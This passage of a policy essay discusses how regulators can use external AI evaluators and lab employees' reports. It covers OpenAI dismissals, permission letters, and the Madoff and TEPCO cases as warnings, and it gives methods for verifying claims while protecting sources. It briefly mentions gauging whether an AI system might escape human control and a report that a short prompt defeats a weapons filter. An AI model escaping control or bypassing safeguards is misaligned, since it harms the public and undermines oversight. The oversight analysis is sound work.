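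Koch and his co-authors treat the dismissals as punishment for sharing information with evaluators. That fits Korbak's account best. It partly fits Balesni's, which involves outside safety organisations, a wider group than evaluators. It doesn't fit Wang's, which is about an email she opened by mistake. The three cases may have little in common beyond the date and OpenAI's label for them.

OpenAI could also be right, since a researcher can talk to METR as part of his job and still send it something he was not allowed to share. But in its statements that week, OpenAI did not identify the documents or messages involved, quote the policies, or say whether METR had asked for the information or whether anyone was harmed. Without those facts, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI retaliated against the researchers, enforced a reasonable rule, or enforced a rule that nobody had explained to them.

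OpenAI's relationship with METR survived, since METR was one of the four organisations named in OpenAI's November agreements. The protocols OpenAI published with those agreements include a section on employee discussions and attestation. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers consider the November conditions unacceptable.

The dismissals may affect evaluators more than the November terms do. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had made people less willing to speak freely about safety. Remaining employees know that a colleague who dealt with METR lost his job over how he did it, but they don't know which message was the problem, so a cautious engineer will probably tell evaluators as little as she can.

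### Written authority for staff who deal with evaluators

A lab can avoid most of this uncertainty by giving every employee who will work with evaluators a short letter of permission before the work starts. Oral permission isn't enough, because the manager who gave it may leave or remember it differently, and the security team that later investigates may never have heard of it.

The letter should cover:

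- **The job.** It names the evaluator and says that answering its questions is part of the employee's work.
- **What she can share without asking.** "Anything about how we tested this model" is clear, whereas "appropriate information" invites an argument later.
- **What needs approval.** The list should be short and specific, for example model weights, customer data and legal advice.
- **Who decides doubtful cases, and by when.** If that person doesn't answer within a day, the evaluator can report the delay.
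- **What happens after a mistake.** If she shares something in good faith that turns out to be restricted, the lab asks the evaluator to delete it and corrects the instructions. Dismissal is for people who knowingly break the rules.

The evaluator should receive a copy, so that it knows when a question might put somebody at risk. Any later change should apply only to future conversations. The lab can also provide a shared folder for documents, which would give both sides a record of what was exchanged. That record would protect both a lab with a genuine complaint and an employee who has done nothing wrong.

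Suppose that on the evening before its evaluators leave, METR asks an engineer why two hours are missing from a log. She knows the answer, but it includes the name of an unreleased model. If she has a letter that lets her share test records and excludes only weights, customer data and legal advice, she can reply that night. Without one, she has to reply vaguely or risk her job by answering fully, and METR may never learn that she knew the answer.

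A letter for a few named contacts doesn't help other employees. Anthropic's general encouragement to share covers far more people, but it would protect them better if the company also promised in writing that nobody will suffer for following it. A regulator can ask any lab that hosts evaluators for both documents. It can also ask how many employees the lab has disciplined over contact with evaluators since the work began, and under which written rule.

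### Using evaluators' work in regulation

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom governments station inside the largest banks. The work is similar, but bank examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR works under a contract, which a lab can decline to renew if it becomes unhappy with its evaluators.

A regulator can learn a good deal from an evaluator's report. If six competent people spent months inside a lab and described a problem, supported by records, the problem probably exists. The evaluators had good reason to stay on good terms with the lab, so any criticism they published deserves particular weight. It is also useful if they state that the lab removed nothing important from the report, or that it removed a great deal.

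Missing criticism is much weaker evidence. Apollo might publish nothing about staff who doubt a test because no one doubts it, or because OpenAI approved nobody who does. Someone might also have told Apollo about the doubt and OpenAI declined to confirm it, but Apollo could then report the refusal. A regulator should look for such refusals first, because each one means an employee said something the company wouldn't confirm.

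The evaluators' overall verdict also needs some caution. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. Labs don't make standardised claims that someone can cleanly check, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Experts can therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence. METR and Anthropic's researchers both found several plausible readings of much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted. If the public version omits the evidence, a regulator that adopts the verdict is relying on the evaluator's judgment alone.

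A regulator with legal powers can ask for more than the public gets. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified external evaluators test their most capable models in some circumstances, so the AI Office should be able to connect a request for evaluators' reports to a lab's duties. It could ask a lab for:

1. the agreement with each evaluator, including any list of approved staff and who drew it up
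2. the unredacted report, such as the one that will go to OpenAI's board committee
3. every request for access or attestation that the lab refused, with its reasons
4. the names of employees who approached an evaluator without prior approval, but only if those employees agree

The last item needs the most care because a hostile manager would want a list of people who tried to speak up. The regulator could instead ask the evaluators to pass on its contact details and let employees decide whether to get in touch.

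Employees should also know that telling an evaluator is not the same as telling the authorities. California's SB 53 protects disclosures only to certain recipients, and an outside nonprofit is not one of them. An engineer who has told METR everything she knows may believe that she has reported the danger, but the regulator may never hear of it, and the law may not protect her if the lab objects to what she said. Evaluators could prevent this misunderstanding by starting every interview with a statement that they are not a public authority and the address of one.

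## Testing what employees say and protecting those who say it

An engineer who tells a regulator that her lab tested the wrong version of a model may be right. She may also have misread a log or missed the meeting where somebody explained the choice, or she may want revenge on the colleague who ran the test. The regulator has to find out which without letting the lab work out who spoke. Two regulators had the information they needed but mishandled it. The SEC failed to check warnings about Bernard Madoff, and Japan's nuclear regulator gave an informant's name to the company he had reported.

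### The warnings about Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing clients with money from new ones, until his arrest in December 2008. The SEC had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. The SEC's Office of Inspector General investigated and hired outside experts to review the agency's examinations of Madoff's firm. The experts' findings are in the office's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009).

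A complaint in 2003 and a referral in 2004, both from highly credible sources, gave specific reasons to think that Madoff might not be trading at all. The SEC had no formal procedure for handling tips and took unreasonably long to start its examinations. Neither examination team had enough expertise to recognise the signs of fraud. The examiners caught Madoff in contradictions but "either disregarded these concerns or simply asked Madoff about them", the inspector general, David Kotz, told the Senate in testimony quoted by Courthouse News.

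The outside experts then tried the check the examiners had skipped. They compared the trades on one client fund's statements for a few days in March 2005 with the trades Madoff's firm had cleared and settled. They concluded that this comparison would probably have exposed the fictitious trades. It would have worked because other organisations held the settlement data, so Madoff could not edit it. One team of examiners had also believed it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that invested with Madoff. An AI regulator should decide in advance which outsiders its staff may question, such as the cloud company that runs a lab's tests.

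The complaints in the review came from outsiders, so the case doesn't show how the SEC would have treated one of Madoff's own staff. But an employee's tip would have gone to the same agency, which would have lacked the same procedure. The SEC's examination office accepted all 37 of the experts' recommendations, which included assessing tips within 30 days and checking a sample of transactions with an independent third party.

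### From a claim to a finding

Suppose the engineer says, "My manager had us test an old version because the new one is dangerous." As with interview answers, the regulator should record each of her three claims separately, along with the evidence that could confirm or refute it.

| Claim | How she knows | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The team tested an earlier version | She loaded it | The test log and the stored copy of the model |
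| The released version is more dangerous | A colleague told her | The same test, run on the released version |
| Her manager chose the earlier version on purpose | She infers it from a remark about the deadline | Messages from that week, and other people who heard the remark |

The first claim, which matters most for the launch, may still be true even if the third is false. Separating the claims also helps the regulator deal with self-interest. If the engineer and her manager want the same promotion, the regulator should be more careful about what she says of his motives, but her ambition doesn't change what is in the log. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), a staff handbook, allows for reports that are only partly right. When the facts are true but pose no danger, staff tell the person which facts they confirmed and explain why they found no safety problem.

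The regulator then looks for a document or a second witness with firsthand knowledge. If three colleagues all heard about the old version from the engineer, the regulator still has only one witness. Records can also disappear, so the regulator should order the lab to preserve the logs of every test on the model before showing interest in a particular test.

Next, the regulator usually has to ask the company, which can explain an odd log entry in an hour and fix a fault the same day. The NRC does this whenever it is "possible and appropriate". It generally holds back if:

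- the company could identify the source from the question
- the question could spoil an investigation
- the accused managers are the people who would handle the reply
- another public body supplied the information and objects

POGO, a group that monitors the US government, argued in 2009 that the NRC should send companies "as few allegations as possible". The NRC's policy at the time was to send as many as possible. An AI regulator could reasonably follow POGO's advice at the start of an inquiry and the NRC's policy later, once it has the logs and therefore much less to lose by asking the company.

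The NRC's letter to the company leaves out anything that could identify the source. It asks the company to report in writing and to justify how many people it interviewed, what it asked them and how large its samples were. NRC staff then check part of the reply independently, for example by confirming that a document the company cites exists and is relevant. The same rule would have greatly improved the examinations of Madoff's firm.

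Finally, the regulator's staff record each claim, the company's reply, what they checked and what they concluded. "We checked and found nothing" and "we could not check" need separate entries. Otherwise an official who reads the file a year later may assume that staff checked a claim when they could not.

### What a second check gains and loses

Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports, and 10 of them describe a real and serious problem that the lab has hidden. Its staff make a quick first check, which passes 80% of those 10 (8 reports) and 20% of the other 90 (18 reports). Only 8 of the 26 reports that pass (31%) describe such a problem. If the regulator announced an investigation into all 26, it would be wrong about 18 of them.

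Now a different person checks the 26 against different evidence, such as the lab's logs, with the same success rates.

| Stage | Reports left | Sound reports among them | Share that are sound | Real problems lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| After the first check | 26 | 8 | 31% | 2 |
| After an independent second check | 10 | 6.4 | 64% | 3.6 |
| After a second check that copies the first | 26 | 8 | 31% | 2 |

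The decimals are averages over many batches of 100. The second check doubles the share of sound reports only because the second reader's mistakes are independent of the first's. A second reader who saw the first verdict and always agreed with it would add nothing, so the second reader should not see that verdict.

The second check misses another 1.6 real problems. Suppose it takes half a working day per report, and a full investigation, which always finds the truth, takes six days. Investigating all 26 reports takes 156 days and finds 8 problems. Checking all 26 again and investigating the 10 that pass takes 73 days and finds 6.4. The regulator saves 83 days of specialists' time, or about 52 days for each extra problem it misses. If one of those problems is a model that helps people make biological weapons, saving 52 days is far too little to justify missing it.

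The second check is much more useful for deciding what to investigate first. If the regulator has time for only ten investigations before a launch, it would find about 3 real problems by picking ten of the 26 at random, and about 6 by picking the ten that passed both checks. It can then work through the other 16 instead of closing them.

That leaves the 74 reports that failed the first check, 2 of which are sound. Rereading ten at random would find at least one of those two only about a quarter of the time. Keeping all 74 searchable and reopening one if somebody else reports the same test takes less work.

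### A paired test of the coordinated channel

A regulator can test whether a lab's coordinators leave out material concerns by asking the same questions in private interviews and comparing the answers. It could do this as follows:

1. Choose questions about several tests, teams and models, and word them to ask for individual doubts, not the company's view.
2. Put each question to the coordinator and, in the same words, to staff chosen by the sampling methods described earlier. Decide by lot which route goes first, because whoever answers second may have heard about the question.
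3. Have someone rewrite all the answers as plain lists of concerns, so that the style doesn't reveal where they came from.
4. Ask two reviewers, working separately, which concerns would change what the regulator does next. They should agree on the criteria before they see any answers.
5. Count the material concerns that came through each route, and check them against records.

The lab should know that the regulator asks some questions twice, but not which ones. Its coordinators may then answer every question more carefully, which would be useful in itself.

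Suppose the test produces 24 material concerns:

| | Raised in interviews | Not raised in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| In the coordinator's answers | 8 | 4 |
| Not in the coordinator's answers | 12 | Unknown |

Staff raised 20 concerns in interviews, and the coordinator left out 12 of them (60%). The coordinator reported 12 concerns in total, including 4 that the interviews missed, perhaps because those came from a team the regulator had not thought to sample. A regulator that counted only the coordinator's omissions would not notice the gaps in its own interviews.

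The regulator can also estimate how many concerns both routes missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. The interviews picked up 8 of the coordinator's 12 concerns, or two-thirds. If they picked up two-thirds of all concerns, the 20 they found imply a total of 30. The two routes together found 24, so they missed about 6. The method assumes that a concern missed by one route is no more likely than others to be missed by the second. That is optimistic, because an engineer who is too frightened to tell the coordinator may not tell an interviewer either, so the true number is probably higher than 6.

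### Telling concealment from disagreement

Before concluding that anyone hid the 12 missing concerns on purpose, the regulator has to find out what happened to each one inside the lab, usually by asking for drafts and internal messages.

| What the regulator finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The reply mentions the doubt and says why the company rejected it | Disagreement, openly reported |
| The coordinator never asked the people who ran the test | Loss without intent, unless the coordinator was avoiding the answer |
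| The team lead thought the doubt was settled and left it out | Loss without intent |
| A draft included the doubt, and someone cut it because the regulator might delay the launch | Concealment |
| The company leaves it out again after a precise follow-up question | Possible concealment, and a reason to demand the drafts |

The regulator can also learn from the direction of the company's factual mistakes. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the regulator finds 12 mistakes and 11 make the model look safer than it is, that would be strong evidence that the answers are slanted, because errors equally likely to go either way would produce such a lopsided result only about 0.3% of the time. It would not show that anyone lied, because optimistic people can slant an answer without noticing. Intent is hard to prove, as David Geisen's case at Davis-Besse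 showed.

### How many cases are enough

If a message shows that a manager cut a warning to keep it from the regulator, the regulator can impose a penalty based on that case alone, but it needs more evidence to judge the whole channel.

With 12 omissions out of 20 concerns, the 95% confidence interval for the channel's true omission rate runs from about 36% to 81%. The regulator knows that the channel omits many staff concerns, but not whether it omits about a third of them or four-fifths. It would need a sample of about 100 concerns to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points.

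Even if staff raise 10 material concerns and the coordinator reports all of them, the channel could still be omitting up to about a quarter of such concerns. That limit falls to about 10% if the coordinator reports 30 out of 30, and to about 5% for 60 out of 60. If only one question in four touches on a concern, finding 30 concerns would take about 120 questions. Thirty concerns from one team are also weaker evidence than thirty from ten teams, because the same manager may have shaped every answer.

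A regulator could sensibly wait for 20 to 30 concerns from several teams before calling a channel good or bad. At one lab, that might take a year or more. Combining results from several labs would be faster, but it would show only how coordinated channels perform in general, and an honest lab could be blamed for problems at the others.

The regulator should give the lab only the totals. A list of the 12 missing concerns would show managers what their staff had said in private.

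### How Japan's regulator exposed its informant

In July 2000, Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked for General Electric (GE) at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, wrote to the Japanese ministry that regulated nuclear safety. He believed that the plant's owner, TEPCO, was concealing a cracked steam dryer (The New York Times, 2011). He said he had to sign an inspection report that left out six cracks serious enough to require replacing the dryer, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002). He gave his real name and address, so the ministry could question him.

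Instead, officials phoned TEPCO the next day (TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*). TEPCO said it could not confirm the problem, and an inspection that September found nothing. According to some sources in Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement*, TEPCO had by then destroyed the records and repaired the equipment. On 25 December the officials asked TEPCO to look again and sent it documents with Sugaoka's signature and notes of their conversations that named him, unnamed sources told The Japan Times (*Agency named Tepco informant*, 2002). The New York Times says that this effectively shut him out of the industry.

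In August 2000, Sugaoka refused to let the ministry reveal his identity, but by November he had agreed that it could tell the people concerned. A review panel that the ministry set up still called it "extremely inappropriate" to show TEPCO his name, because TEPCO did not need it to investigate. A regulator should therefore disclose a source's name only if the source consents and the regulator cannot make progress without disclosing it, which is close to the NRC's rule.

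The panel also criticised officials for not contacting Sugaoka directly early on. In November he had sent a second tip, about a wrench left inside a reactor. The ministry asked TEPCO about reactor 1, but GE confirmed in May 2002 that the incident had happened at reactor 3.

The inquiry made progress only when the regulator went to a second source, GE, which it decided to question in October 2001. By the following March, GE had told the regulator about suspected falsification in other reports, revealing far more than the informant had. The regulator announced 29 suspected cases in August 2002, and TEPCO's chairman and president resigned. The regulator later found no problem in 13 of the 29 cases.

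The regulator defended its two-year delay partly by saying it needed time to protect the informant, according to *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* by the anti-nuclear group CNIC. After the leak of the informant's identity came out, the minister reprimanded the agency's chief and five other officials (The Japan Times' *Nuclear safety chief hit for leaking whistle-blower's identity* (2002)). The panel proposed a committee of outside experts to oversee how the agency handled informants' reports. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *原子力施設安全情報申告制度運用要領* (2012, revised 2018) still provides for one.

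### Hiding a source in a small team

Removing a source's name is often not enough to protect them at an AI lab, because so few people know about any one test. Suppose eight people ran a test, five of them attended a meeting about it, and two of those five saw a certain chart. A question that mentions the meeting and the chart narrows the possible sources from eight people to two. Before sending a question, the regulator should count how many people at the lab could know everything it reveals. If there are fewer than ten, say, it should remove details or ask about several tests at once. It should also write every question from scratch and never forward the source's own documents. TEPCO got Sugaoka's signature from documents that had been forwarded to it.

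The regulator can also protect a source by grouping questions. If it sends each lab 20 equally specific questions a month, 19 drawn by lot from the lab's own documents and one prompted by a tip, a manager has no good way to tell which question came from the tip. This works only if the batches arrive every month, whether or not anyone has reported anything. The regulator can also send the same question to every lab.

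Waiting a few weeks makes it harder to connect a question to an interview, but a launch may be days away. In that case, the regulator could ask for the relevant log as part of a standard request it makes before every launch, or test the model itself if the law allows. If the danger is urgent and severe, the NRC normally goes straight to the company and tries to let the informant know. Staff should hear about this exception before they report. The NRC also warns people that it may have to disclose their identity in other circumstances, such as under a court order or freedom-of-information law. A new AI law could exempt records that identify informants from freedom-of-information requests.

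These measures will not help much if the engineer has already argued with her manager about the test, because he may think of her first, however vague the question. The regulator should warn her of this risk and let her decide whether it asks the question, except in an emergency.

The regulator's own staff can also leak the names of employees who make reports. The NRC shows names only to staff who need them and generally leaves them out of the meetings where officials decide how to handle a report. Its inspectors check a report without knowing who made it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*. This makes a leak less likely, but an inspector with a technical question has to send it through a colleague, who may garble it. A regulator could let the inspector and the employee exchange secure messages, with the employee identified only by a code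 number.

### Handling secrets

Some reports contain information that would be dangerous if it leaked, such as a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The NRC reminds anyone with a security concern of the rules for sending classified material, and makes separate arrangements if the setting isn't safe. An AI regulator could ask for such reports in two stages. An engineer would first describe the kind of problem ("a short prompt defeats the weapons filter") without giving the prompt itself. A cleared specialist would then arrange a secure way to receive the rest, or watch her demonstrate it.

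The regulator rarely needs to hold the most valuable secrets. It can check which version a team tested by comparing digital fingerprints (short codes calculated from a file) without copying the model. The engineer shouldn't copy the model's weights to prove her point, since that would create a new danger and give the lab a good reason to dismiss her.

Secrecy also limits what the regulator can later tell an employee who reports a concern. If a security concern might affect many nuclear plants, the NRC's letter to the person who raised it repeats the concern but gives no details of the evaluation or the conclusion. That is sensible, but an engineer who gets such a letter may think nobody did anything. The regulator should explain this limit when she first reports her concern, and could offer to brief her in person if she is cleared to hear more.

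### How often people suffer for reporting

Surveys give very different answers.

| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| ECI (2023), a business-ethics organisation | 46% of employees worldwide who reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation |
| An earlier round, in Corporate Compliance Insights' *Global Workplace Survey* | From 29% in China to 74% in India |
| EY's *Global Integrity Report* | 16% of employees, and four in ten board members, had suffered retaliation or seen someone else face adverse consequences |

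The surveys asked different questions of different people, so a regulator shouldn't average them. They also measure retaliation as employees perceived it. An employee may blame her report for a bad review she would have received anyway, or never learn that it was the reason she wasn't promoted. Beri and Baker's 57–67% came from well-known whistleblowers, who are not typical. These figures cover workers in general. Lab staff could fare better, because they can often find another well-paid job, or worse, because they may have millions of dollars in equity to lose. Still, retaliation is common enough for a sensible engineer to worry about it. The employment law firm Outten & Golden cites a 2025 survey in which 59% of people who would not report misconduct gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

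An AI regulator can collect better figures itself. It could contact every source after three, six and twelve months and ask about specifics such as pay, projects, system access and meeting invitations. It then needs to compare the sources with similar colleagues who reported nothing, because people lose projects for many reasons and a single case can stay disputed for months, as the dismissals at OpenAI have. If 6 of 20 sources lost responsibilities within a year, compared with 10% of those colleagues, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad only about 1% of the time. To avoid exposing anyone, the regulator should request pay and role changes for all research staff at the same time every year.
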